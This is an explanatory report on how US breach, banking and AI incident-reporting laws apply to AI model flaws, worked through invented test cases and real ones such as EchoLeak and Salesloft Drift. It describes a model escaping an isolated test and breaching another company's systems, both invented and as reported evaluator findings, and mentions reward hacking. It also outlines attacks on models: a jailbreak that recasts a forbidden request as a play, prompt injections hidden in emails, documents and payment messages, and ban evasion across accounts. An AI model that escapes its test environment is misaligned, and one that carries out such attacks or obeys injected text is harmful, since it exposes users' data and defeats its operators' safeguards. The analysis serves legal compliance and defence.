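# US incident-reporting laws and AI model flaws: what must be reported, when and to whom

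## Model flaws, incidents and the parts of a reporting law

An incident-reporting law requires a company to notify someone, usually a government office but sometimes its customers or investors, when something has gone wrong with its systems. The United States has no general law of this kind, but it has many narrower ones. State laws on leaked personal data came first, starting in 2003. Federal rules for banks, critical infrastructure and listed companies followed, and since 2025 California, New York and Illinois have added laws on the most powerful AI models. Legislators and regulators wrote the older rules with hacked computers and stolen records in mind, but AI models can go wrong in ways that involve neither. For example, a user may get a chatbot to give instructions that its developer trained it to withhold, and the developer may learn of the method long before it harms anyone, if it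 ever does. Whether the developer must then report it, how fast and to whom depends on how each law defines its terms.

### What counts as a model flaw

A model flaw is a weakness in an AI model or its safeguards that lets the model do what its developer meant to prevent, whether or not anyone has used the weakness. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting such problems, uses the word in much the same way. "Flaw" is its broadest category and includes problems that involve no malice and have so far done no damage.

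The best-known kind is the jailbreak, an input or method that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. For example, a user who is refused a recipe for a nerve agent might get it by recasting the request as a scene in a play. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes this as a direct attack because the person typing is the attacker. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while others, which developers call universal, work across many forbidden requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, considers universal jailbreaks the most likely to lead to real harm.

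"Safeguard bypass" is a wider term than "jailbreak". It covers any defeat of the protections around a model, including its filters, its monitors and the controls on user accounts. For example, a customer banned for writing malware might return under five new names and spread the work so thinly that no monitor detects it, which would bypass the safeguards without tricking the model. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first generation of these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so about one attempt in 23 still succeeded.

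In a prompt injection, the user is typically the victim. An attacker hides text in material the model will read, and the text makes the model act against its user or operator. Vassilev and colleagues give an example in which an attacker's instructions could make an assistant built into an email program forward certain messages to the attacker's inbox. The attack works because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

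A dangerous capability is an ability, such as helping with weapons or hacking autonomously, that could enable severe harm. It is an unusual kind of flaw because it can arise without any malfunction. For example, a developer might discover that its new model can break into a company's network from start to finish with no human help. The model may just have become very good at programming, but the developer now needs to keep people from misusing that ability. A jailbreak that would have been a nuisance in a weaker model is therefore serious in this one.

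### A weakness is not an event

A vulnerability is a weakness, such as an unlocked window, and an incident is an event, such as a burglary. Federal law also distinguishes the two. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) for the work of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a "security vulnerability" is an attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. An "incident" is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen definitions, and most of them likewise concern what someone could do with a weakness, not what anyone has done.

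Most US reporting laws require reports of events, so they usually don't cover a flaw that nobody has exploited. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is narrower still, excluding occurrences that imminently, but not actually, jeopardize a system, according to the text on govinfo. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, but it too requires reports of a vulnerability only once it is being actively exploited. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements have had to give early warning of such vulnerabilities within 24 hours of becoming aware of them, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance.

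There are decent reasons to build a law around events. An event has a date, from which a reporting deadline can run, and often a victim. AI models also have a great many weaknesses that have no date or victim; Vassilev and colleagues judged the models of early 2025 still highly vulnerable to direct attack. An office that received a report of every jailbreak would get more reports than it could handle. The drawback of reporting events is that the report comes after the best chance to prevent them. This drawback is greater when one flaw affects several companies' models, because, as Longpre and colleagues found, the organizations that receive flaw reports do not share them by default.

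A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but did not, which places it between an unexploited flaw and actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they disagree on whether to count near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near-harm. California's "critical safety incident", the term that triggers reports under its 2025 AI law, mostly covers harm but includes one kind of deceptive model behavior that need not have hurt anyone. Older safety fields use broader definitions. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites the National Transportation Safety Board, whose list of reportable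 incidents includes some malfunctions that injure nobody. A near miss is still an event, such as an engine failure on a plane that lands safely, so a jailbreak that exists only in a researcher's notes does not qualify.

Flaws are also harder to distinguish from incidents in AI models. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. An intruder who breaks into a server may leave altered files or a strange login, while someone who jailbreaks a chatbot leaves a conversation in a log among millions of others. The developer may know that a jailbreak method works without knowing whether anyone has used it.

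Incidents also differ in who is harmed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, observes that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor, a vulnerable system and an operator who suffers the harm. Safety work is instead concerned with protecting outsiders from the AI system. A jailbreak used for fraud raises both concerns, since the attacker defeats the developer's protections and a third party loses money. In *AI Incident Management* (2026), slides for a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon propose sorting cases by whether the AI is the object or the subject. They class prompt injection and model theft as attacks on AI, and criminal assistance and reward hacking (a model gaming its objective) as misuse or malfunction. The federal definition of "incident" concerns the security of information and systems, so it fits attacks far more easily than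 misuse.

### Coordinated disclosure and embargoes

People who find flaws follow reporting customs that developed in cybersecurity over about 30 years. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines coordinated disclosure for software as telling the maker first and going public only after the maker has had enough time to deal with the problem. This is because a public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one exists, according to CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. The agreed period of secrecy, called an embargo, is fragile. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists some causes of failure, such as a second report of the same flaw, unexpected press attention, or several affected vendors with incompatible policies. A legal deadline that falls during the embargo puts further strain on it.

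The custom worked for EchoLeak, a flaw in the AI office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how a single crafted email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider, partly by evading Microsoft's prompt-injection filter. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was out by the time Willison (2025) wrote about it on 11 June in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Dissent (2025) noted in *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts* that Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

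The custom fits jailbreaks less well because it assumes a flaw can be fixed, and for many model flaws the developer can only make the behavior rarer. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a universal jailbreak can count as one only if a specific and feasible technical fix exists. Most other problems with a model's conduct go into a separate class of behavioral flaws. Some developers invite reports. For example, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invites reports of universal jailbreaks that draw out information on subjects such as biological threats. But reporting channels still have gaps. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let the reporter stay anonymous, and many jailbreaks are just posted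 on social media.

### Four questions for every law

Reporting laws differ a good deal in length and vocabulary, but four questions bring out what each of them requires.

1. Whom does the law cover? The duty may fall on the company that trained a model, on a business that uses it, or on both. The company that knows about a flaw may not be the one that has to report it.
2. What event triggers the duty? This is the law's trigger, and for model flaws it generally decides the matter. Some triggers require actual harm, others unauthorized access, others a raised risk.
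3. When does the clock start? A deadline of 72 hours means little until one knows what the hours run from. It could be the event itself, its discovery, or the moment when the company concludes that the event meets the definition, and weeks can separate them.
4. Who receives the report, and what may they do with it? An office may be free to publish a report, pass it to other agencies or use it in an enforcement case, or the law may forbid some of this. The answer matters most when the report describes a jailbreak that still works.

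### Six test cases

The following cases are invented so that each law can be applied to the same facts. In each case, the developer is a US company with annual revenue above $500 million, and its model is a frontier model. The three state AI laws define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

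In the *privately reported jailbreak* case, an independent researcher finds a universal jailbreak and sends it to the developer in confidence. The developer confirms that it works but needs several weeks to block it. The developer finds no sign in its logs that anyone else has used it, and nobody has been harmed.

In the *jailbreak used by criminals* case, a gang finds a similar method and keeps it secret. The gang uses the model to help break into a dozen companies and extort about $20 million from them, until the developer's monitoring staff notice the accounts. Nobody is physically injured, and the gang never enters the developer's computers.

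In the *data leak by prompt injection*, one of the developer's customers has given its staff an AI assistant with access to their files. An outsider emails an employee a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant sends the outsider the unencrypted names and Social Security numbers of 3,000 people in several states. The customer's security team finds the transfer two weeks later. No one has yet reported any fraud.

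In the case of the *stolen weights*, intruders break into the developer's network and copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the copy can run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer's security staff discover the theft within days. The intruders took no customer data, and nobody has traced any injury or loss to the stolen copy.

The *dangerous capability found in testing* is a new model's ability to carry out an attack on a well-defended corporate network without human help. The developer's own testers discover it before release. No outsider has access to the model, nobody has used the ability outside the test, and the developer postpones the release while it works on safeguards.

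In the *model escaping a test* case, a developer hires an outside evaluator to measure its model's hacking skills in an isolated environment. Though nobody told it to leave the test, the model gets out through a gap in the isolation, enters an unrelated company's computers and reads internal files. The evaluator finds the intrusion in its records and informs the developer. The unrelated company spends several days on repairs, and nobody is injured.

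Several of these have close real-world parallels. EchoLeak could have caused the data leak, but no one seems to have used it. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), a prompt injection that exposed the chats and personal information of people using Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, still worked in August 2026, although the flaw had been reported in June. On the criminal side, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial tool for attacking computer systems on top of jailbroken Claude models.

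Models have also escaped from tests. In late July 2026 the evaluator Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the breaches as a single issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) found that Google was the last to do so.

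## State data breach laws since 2003, applied to leaks through AI models

California's breach notification law, the first in the country, took effect in 2003. It rests on the idea that people whose account or identity numbers have leaked can protect themselves only if someone tells them. Other states copied it. New York's governor signed a version in August 2005, according to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart*. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Data Breaches* lists laws in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

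That purpose explains why California's law depends on who obtained the data, whatever the technical cause. Someone whose Social Security number has reached a stranger needs to freeze their credit whether the stranger guessed a password, stole a laptop or tricked a chatbot. A flaw in an AI model can therefore trigger the law if personal data gets out. If none does, the law doesn't apply, however dangerous the flaw is, so it doesn't cover the privately reported jailbreak or the dangerous capability found in testing.

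State attorneys general have begun to say explicitly that breach laws apply to AI. In February 2026, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong reminded businesses that the state's breach law applies when they deploy AI systems, according to Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026). Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell had already taken the same position in an advisory, which Mondaq's *Massachusetts AG Campbell Issues Advisory on Artificial Intelligence* summarizes.

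### California's definition of a breach

Section 1798.82 of the California Civil Code, in the current text on Counsel Stack, defines a breach as "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data that compromises the security, confidentiality, or integrity" of personal information that a business maintains. The business must notify every California resident whose unencrypted information an unauthorized person has acquired or is reasonably believed to have acquired. A weakness that would let someone acquire the data does not by itself require notice.

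"Personal information" is a closed list. It covers a person's name in combination with one of these:

- a Social Security, driver's license, passport or similar government number
- a financial account or card number, with any code needed to use it
- medical, health insurance or genetic information
- biometric data used to authenticate someone, or data from license plate readers

A username or email address with its password also counts, even without a name, but a name with a home address does not. Much of what people tell chatbots is therefore outside the law, even if its release would be embarrassing. Medical information is the most likely exception, because the definition includes information about a person's "mental or physical condition". A leaked log in which a named user describes their depression would probably qualify, unless a court held that the definition's closing words, "by a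 health care professional", also apply to "mental or physical condition".

A company does not have to give notice if the thief obtained only encrypted data and not the key. This exception will rarely help a company whose AI assistant leaks files. The system has to decrypt a file before the assistant can read it, so an attacker who controls the assistant receives plain text.

The section also makes an exception when an employee or agent acquires data in good faith for the company's purposes, provided that nobody misuses the data or discloses it further. If an internal assistant shows a payroll clerk the wrong person's record, the company can normally rely on this exception. The section has no general exception for leaks that seem unlikely to hurt anyone.

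### Thirty days in California and New York

Until the end of 2025, California required notice of a breach "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the state's Attorney General had received notices that year of more than 240 breaches, each affecting over 500 residents, and that many arrived more than a year after the intruder first got in. The bill it analyzed passed the Senate 39–0 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must now notify residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach or learning of it from someone else. A company that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send the Attorney General a sample of the notice within 15 calendar days of notifying them. Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements* explains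 that this duty dates from 2012 but previously had no deadline.

A company may take longer than the 30 days if it needs the time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems, and the section sets no outer limit. New York had a similar allowance until its legislature deleted it in December 2024 (New York State Legislature, *NY SB 2659*, 2025). The table compares the current versions of the two laws, using the text of New York's General Business Law 899-aa on FindLaw.

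| | California, Civil Code 1798.82 | New York, General Business Law 899-aa |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unauthorized acquisition | Unauthorized access or acquisition |
| Notice to residents | 30 calendar days from discovery or notification | 30 days from discovery |
| Grounds for delay | Police investigation; finding the scope and restoring systems | Police investigation only |
| Notice to state offices | Attorney General, if over 500 residents receive notice | Attorney General, department of state and state police, if any resident must receive notice |
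| Exception for low risk | None | Inadvertent disclosure by an authorized person, if misuse is unlikely |

In 2019 New York became the fifth state to count access to data as a breach, even without acquisition, according to ZwillGen's *New York Becomes Fifth State to Define a Breach to Include “Access” to Information* (2019). In New York, signs that someone viewed the data can be enough, whereas signs of acquisition include downloading, copying and fraudulent use. The difference hardly matters when a chatbot displays a record on an outsider's screen, since the outsider's computer has received a copy. It matters more when a company's logs show that a hijacked AI agent opened a file but not whether any data left the company's systems.

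New York's exception for inadvertent disclosure could cover an employee who pastes customer records into the wrong AI tool. The company must record in writing why it thinks misuse is unlikely and keep the record for five years. If more than 500 New Yorkers are affected, it must send the Attorney General a copy within ten days. A company would struggle to use this exception after a prompt injection, because the attacker obtained the data deliberately.

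### The prompt-injection leak, day by day

In the hypothetical test case, an outsider's email makes an AI assistant send out the names and Social Security numbers of 3,000 people on 2 March 2026. Of those people, 900 live in California and 400 live in New York.

The business that gave its staff the assistant owns the records, so it must notify the people in them, even though the flaw is in another company's model. The model's developer has a duty only if it "maintains" the data, for example because its servers store the files or a log of what the assistant did with them. In that case, it must tell the business immediately after discovering the breach. If the assistant runs entirely on the business's own computers, the developer does not maintain the data and has no duty to notify anyone. If the business ran payroll for other firms, those firms would own the records and would have to notify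 their own employees.

The dates then follow.

1. On 2 March the data leaves. No clock runs yet.
2. On 16 March the business's security team finds the transfer, and the 30 days begin in both states.
3. On 15 April the time for telling residents runs out. The business could take longer in California if it were still establishing the scope, but not in New York. The New York offices must hear too, and so must the state's financial regulator if the business is a bank or insurer under its rules.
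4. On 30 April the California Attorney General's copy is due, assuming that the business notified residents on the last permitted day.

If the developer had detected the transfer through its own monitoring on 9 March and told the business that day, the California deadline would have been 8 April. Data Protection Report's *California Tightens Data Breach Notification Timelines, Imposes 30-Day Notice Requirement* (2025) confirms that the data owner's 30 days start when it receives such a warning.

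California prescribes headings for the notice, such as "What Happened?", and requires a general description of the incident. If Social Security numbers leaked, a business that was the source of the breach must also offer any identity theft services free for at least 12 months. The notice need not name the model or explain the injection, so the Attorney General may learn that 900 Californians had their data leaked without learning of the flaw. The developer's other customers, whose assistants are vulnerable to the same email, will not learn of it through this law.

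The penalties for failing to notify are modest. In New York, a court can fine a company that knowingly or recklessly failed to send notices $5,000 or up to $20 per missed notice, whichever is greater, with the per-notice total capped at $250,000. For 400 residents, the fine is at most $8,000, though the court may also award the victims their losses.

### Why Drift led to notices and EchoLeak did not

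The largest documented data theft involving an AI product relied on stolen tokens, digital keys that let one program act inside another, rather than on tricking a model. Customers of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, use these tokens to connect it to their Salesforce records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe how thieves exported large volumes of those records between 8 and 18 August 2025, then searched them for passwords and access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

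The same thieves used the same method against all of these organizations, but each organization's duties depended on what its records contained. Numerous victims reported losing business contact details and support information, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. California's list includes neither contact details nor software access keys, although a thief may value the keys more than a Social Security number. The software company Elastic found possible credentials in one exposed inbox and warned the affected customers through its ordinary support channels.

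OneDigital, an investment adviser, had to notify people because its records held names with Social Security numbers. Salesforce warned it of a possible incident on 22 August 2025, according to the letter OneDigital (2026) sent to Maine. The company investigated, reviewed the data and began mailing notices on 8 April 2026. Its entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2026) lists 28,414 people, 73 of them in Maine, and gives 22 December 2025 as the date of discovery.

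The notices went out 229 days after Salesforce's warning and 107 days after the date OneDigital counts as discovery. California's new deadline was not yet in force when the warning came, but a similar case today would depend heavily on two points that SB 446 leaves open: whether news of a "possible" breach starts the notification period, and how long a company may spend determining the scope. If both were read in the company's favor, a seven-month wait could be lawful even under the new deadline.

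EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, resembles the test case far more closely than Drift does, but it triggered no breach law because nobody is known to have acquired data with it. Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack sent data out through a Microsoft Teams service on Copilot's list of approved addresses, so a real theft could have looked much like normal traffic. A company has to notify people when it reasonably believes that someone took their data, and it is less likely to believe this if its logs record little.

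Customers may also have to rely on the vendor's word. The Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, an entry for a later Copilot flaw, says customers don't need to do anything to resolve it. However, the customers own the data and would have to send the notices if anyone had exploited the flaw.

### Personal data inside a model's weights

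Language models memorize some of their training text, and users can sometimes get a model to repeat it. If an outsider gets a model to print a real Californian's name and Social Security number, it is unclear whether the developer has had a breach under section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code. The section does not mention models, so the answer depends on its general wording.

Much of that wording supports treating the leak as a breach. The weights are computerized data, Social Security numbers are on the list, and the outsider now has one. Finding the number on a public website does not exempt the developer, because the exclusion for public information covers only what governments lawfully release from their records. The encryption exception does not apply either, because data is "encrypted" only if a generally accepted security technology makes it unreadable. Training a model is not such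 a technology, even though nobody can read the number by looking at the weights.

The developer's best reply is that it does not "maintain" the person's information, because it keeps billions of numbers, none of which is a record of anybody. The section partly supports this reply, because it defines genetic data as any data "regardless of its format" but does not use that phrase for Social Security numbers. The developer could add that it neither owns nor licenses text scraped from the web. A company that maintains data without owning or licensing it has to notify only the owner, and here there may be no identifiable owner.

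Connecticut's memorandum weakens the first of these replies. According to *Old Dog, New Tricks* (Charfoos and Reed, 2026), the memorandum requires businesses to honor requests for access and deletion even after personal data has gone into an AI system. This requirement comes from the state's privacy act, not its breach law, and does not bind California. Still, a company that must delete a person's data from a model will struggle to argue that it does not hold the data there. On balance, a confirmed extraction of a real name and number looks like a breach.

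The stolen weights are a harder case, because the thieves have the whole model but may never extract anyone's data. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model outputs certain people's numbers, it could reasonably believe that the thieves had acquired those. For everyone else in the training data, it would be guessing. Notifying all of them could be practical, since California allows substitute notice when more than 500,000 people are affected or the company lacks their contact details. The company must then email those whose addresses it has, post the notice on its website for 30 days and notify statewide media. But the section requires a reasonable belief about particular residents' information, and the theft of weights alone does not clearly justify that belief.

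### Researchers who see real records

A security researcher who tests an AI assistant may receive someone's medical file as proof that the attack works. Neither California's nor New York's definition of a breach requires bad intent. IAPP's *Data breach preparedness and response in a world of white hat hackers* concludes that such access is likely a breach in states that don't require a risk of harm, while in other states a company can argue that a well-meaning researcher poses none. It recommends setting up a bug bounty, a program that pays for reported flaws, before anyone finds one. The program can bring researchers under the good-faith exception by designating them as the company's agents. Designating them afterwards is much harder and may be impossible.

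Practice varies widely on notifying people whose data a security company or researcher has obtained. In 2021 Indiana notified nearly 750,000 people that a company, UpGuard, had improperly accessed their answers to a COVID-19 survey, although UpGuard had signed a certificate that it had destroyed the data, according to the Indiana Department of Health's *State Notifying Hoosiers About Improper Access of Contact Tracing Information* (2021). UpGuard replied that the data had been open to anyone on the internet and that UpGuard itself had alerted the state, according to Jercich's *Indiana says cybersecurity company 'improperly accessed' COVID-19 data*. By contrast, the Black Hat talk *Bug Hunters Dump User Data. Can They Keep it?* (2022) described a large technology company that never disclosed that its bounty program had left a researcher holding about 50,000 users' personal data.

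In a 2025 case involving a hiring chatbot that Paradox.ai built for McDonald's, researchers found a way to reach 64 million sets of applicants' records, according to Communications of the ACM. Paradox.ai said in a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2025) that the researchers had viewed and downloaded only five chats with candidates' information and that no Social Security numbers were exposed. If the chats held only names and contact details, California's law did not require notice, and would not have required it even if the researchers had copied 64 million such records. Researchers can avoid triggering a notice requirement by planting invented records and attacking only those, since they then obtain nobody's personal information.

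The good-faith exception does not cover the case of the model that escaped a test, because its evaluator was working for the developer, not for the company whose files the model read. If the files held Social Security numbers, the company would probably have to notify any affected New Yorkers because the numbers had been accessed, even if no one had acquired them. In California, it would first have to determine whether the evaluator had acquired the numbers, since the evaluator's records of the test may contain copies. States can also respond to such an intrusion in other ways. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states demanding answers about the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

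## Banking and New York financial rules, 2017 to 2026

Breach laws are meant to help people whose data has leaked. Bank regulators also need to know whether a bank can keep operating, so financial rules cover disrupted operations as well as stolen records. A bank that can't process payments may harm thousands of customers who have lost no data, and the disruption can spread to other banks. The financial rules set reporting deadlines in hours and mostly apply to the banks and insurers that use AI models, not the companies that train them.

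### New York's Part 500

The New York State Department of Financial Services supervises banks, insurers and other companies that hold a license or charter under the state's financial laws. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, took effect on 1 March 2017. National banks hold federal charters, so Part 500 generally does not cover them.

The regulation defines a "cybersecurity event" broadly, as "any act or attempt, successful or unsuccessful," to gain unauthorized access to an information system or its contents, or to disrupt or misuse them. A customer who jailbreaks a bank's chatbot is arguably misusing it, even if the customer is authorized to use it and never sees anyone else's data. On that reading, a failed jailbreak is also a cybersecurity event, because the definition covers unsuccessful attempts.

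Companies do not have to report every event. The New York Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) attached the reporting duty to a narrower term, "cybersecurity incident". It kept "event" for other duties, as Data Protection Report's *NYDFS finalizes cybersecurity rule amendments* (2023) explains. An incident is an event at the company, an affiliate or a third-party service provider that meets at least one of these conditions:

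1. It affects the company and obliges it to notify a government body or other supervisor.
2. It is reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of the company's normal operations.
3. It results in ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, within a material part of the company's systems.

The first two conditions date from 2017, and the amendment added the third. The first depends on the reporting requirements of other laws. For example, a bank that must notify New York's Attorney General about leaked Social Security numbers has also had an incident under Part 500. It must notify the Department within 72 hours and its customers within 30 days.

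Those 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred. The regulation requires notice "as promptly as possible" but sets no limit on how long the determination may take. Lawyers are typically involved in that determination, according to a Pillsbury checklist. After the first notice, the company must send updates and answer the Department's questions. Most companies must also plan for a root cause analysis of how and why an event happened. The Department can therefore find out how a prompt injection worked, which an attorney general would not learn from an ordinary breach notice.

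A company that makes an extortion payment must report it within 24 hours and explain within 30 days why it had to pay and what alternatives it considered. The duty applies to any "event", which is a broad term. If a hacker jailbreaks a bank's assistant, does no damage and demands $50,000 to keep the method secret, the bank does not have to report the jailbreak, but it must report any payment within 24 hours.

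Part 500 also covers events at third-party service providers, which are outside companies that handle or can access a financial company's nonpublic information while serving it. An AI developer is one if its servers process a bank's customer chats, but not if the bank runs a downloaded model on its own computers. The bank makes the report even when the event happened at the developer. Providers used to send notices for all their customers at once, but Troutman Pepper (2022) expected that to change because of an answer the Department published in January 2022.

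An AI developer that supplies a bank has no duty to notify the New York Department of Financial Services unless the developer itself holds a New York financial license. It may have a contractual duty to tell the bank about a cybersecurity event, because Part 500 requires banks to have guidelines on such notice from vendors. Those guidelines need only cover events that directly affect the bank's systems or its nonpublic information. If intruders copied only the developer's model weights, a contract that met just this minimum would not require the developer to tell the bank.

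### The federal 36-hour rule

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of most US banks. Banks have had to comply with the agencies' joint rule, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), since 1 May 2022. The rule has a two-step test.

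First, there must be a "computer-security incident", an occurrence that does actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. Second, the incident must be a "notification incident". This means that it has materially disrupted or degraded one of the following, or is reasonably likely to:

- the bank's ability to carry out its operations or serve a material portion of its customers
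- a business line whose failure would cost the bank as a whole a material amount of revenue, profit or value
- operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States

The bank must notify its federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that a notification incident has occurred.

The agencies' draft definition of a computer-security incident was wider, covering potential harm and violations of a bank's security or acceptable use policies. A jailbreak will usually violate an acceptable use policy. Many commenters warned that banks would report too much, and the agencies dropped both parts. They also replaced "could" disrupt with "reasonably likely to" disrupt, to exclude outcomes that are "merely possible, or within imagination". A near miss now counts only to the extent that it did actual harm. The changes probably prevented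 few reports of jailbreaks, since even the draft required a threat to the bank's operations, its customers' access to accounts or financial stability.

The cause of an incident does not matter under the rule. Its examples include ransomware, an attack that blocks customers' access to their accounts for more than four hours, and a failed system upgrade. A faulty update to an AI model that locked most customers out would therefore count. Part 500 is narrower because a cybersecurity event requires an "act or attempt".

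Some commenters asked for a 72-hour deadline, to match New York's, and one wanted at least five business days for banks with under $20 billion in assets. The agencies kept the 36-hour deadline but generally do not expect to act against a bank that reports an incident by mistake.

A rule in force since September 2023 gives federally insured credit unions 72 hours to notify their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, once they reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred. Nonbank financial companies have had to report certain events to the Federal Trade Commission since 13 May 2024, according to a comparison by CSBS (2024), the association of state bank supervisors.

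### Whether an AI developer is a bank service provider

The 36-hour rule also requires a "bank service provider" to notify each affected bank as soon as possible after determining that it has had a computer-security incident that has materially disrupted or degraded its services for four or more hours, or is reasonably likely to. The rule sets no fixed number of hours for this notice. The bank then decides whether it has a notification incident of its own.

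A company is a provider if its services fall under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets federal agencies regulate and examine certain work that outsiders do for banks. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Long-Awaited Computer Security Incident Notice Rules* mentions data processing, internet banking and mobile banking among these services. A developer is probably a provider if its hosted model screens a bank's payments for fraud, which is data processing, or answers customers in the bank's app, which is part of mobile banking. A subscription that staff use to draft marketing copy is harder to fit under the Act. A developer that only publishes its model's weights performs no service for the bank.

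The agencies refused to limit the definition to significant or high-risk providers. They also refused to extend it to every company with access to bank customers' information, which would have covered many AI developers whether or not the Act applied to them. They adopted the rule a year before ChatGPT appeared, and none of its seven examples involves an AI model, so a developer could still dispute this reading. If the bank buys its chatbot from a software company that rents the model from a developer, the software company is the more obvious provider, and the developer may not know which banks use its model.

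Even a developer that is clearly a provider would seldom have to report a flaw, since a jailbreak doesn't interrupt the service. But if the developer blocked a jailbreak by taking its model offline for a day without warning, it would probably have to tell its bank customers about the outage.

### One bank and three attacks

Suppose a New York-chartered bank, supervised by both the Department and the FDIC, uses a developer's hosted language model to answer customers in its app and to check payments for fraud, including the messages customers attach to transfers. In each version below, the attack happens at 9 a.m. on Monday, and by 9 a.m. on Tuesday the bank has determined what happened and how serious it is.

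| Attack | Notice to the FDIC under the 36-hour rule | Notice to the Department under Part 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that causes no loss | None | None |
| A prompt injection that exposes customer data | None | By 9 a.m. Friday |
| A prompt injection that halts payments | By 9 p.m. Wednesday | By 9 a.m. Friday |

In the first version, a customer gets the assistant to write a convincing phishing email. This is probably a cybersecurity event, but it meets none of the three conditions for an incident. The federal rule does not apply either, because nothing has harmed the bank's systems or data. The bank must still address the weakness, because Part 500 requires most companies to fix vulnerabilities in good time, starting with the riskiest. It must also keep records of any major repairs for five years, but it has to give them to the Department only on request.

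In the second case, a fraudster uploads a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant sends back the names and Social Security numbers of 600 New York customers. The bank must notify the state's Attorney General under the breach law, and that duty meets the first condition in Part 500. Under the federal rule, the leak is a computer-security incident because it harmed confidentiality, but it is not a notification incident because the bank is still serving its customers normally. The bank should still notify the FDIC under older guidance on unauthorized access to customer information.

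In the third, an attacker sends dozens of tiny transfers with instructions hidden in their messages. The fraud model starts marking almost every payment as suspicious, and the bank cannot release most customers' payments until the evening. The bank has failed to serve a material portion of its customers, so it must notify the FDIC. It must also notify the Department, both because the attack harmed its operations and because it has to notify a government body. Customers get no breach notice because nobody obtained their data. If a bad software update had caused the same stoppage, the bank would still have to notify the FDIC, but it could argue that Part 500 did not apply.

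An attack that makes the fraud model approve payments is harder to classify. If thieves took $3 million this way from a large bank, the loss might not be material to the bank, and its other business would continue. The bank would probably have to file a suspicious activity report, which federal law requires for suspected crimes. Read literally, Part 500 would then also require notice to the Department, because the bank had to notify a government body. Section 500.17 does not mention suspicious activity reports, so a bank might well dispute that filing one triggers this requirement.

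The developer may notice an attack before the bank does. If it saw the injection on Monday but didn't tell the bank until Thursday, the bank's 36-hour and 72-hour deadlines would still run from when the bank determined that an incident had occurred. A developer's delay can therefore mean that regulators learn of an incident later, even though the bank meets its deadlines.

### Updating a risk assessment and reporting an incident

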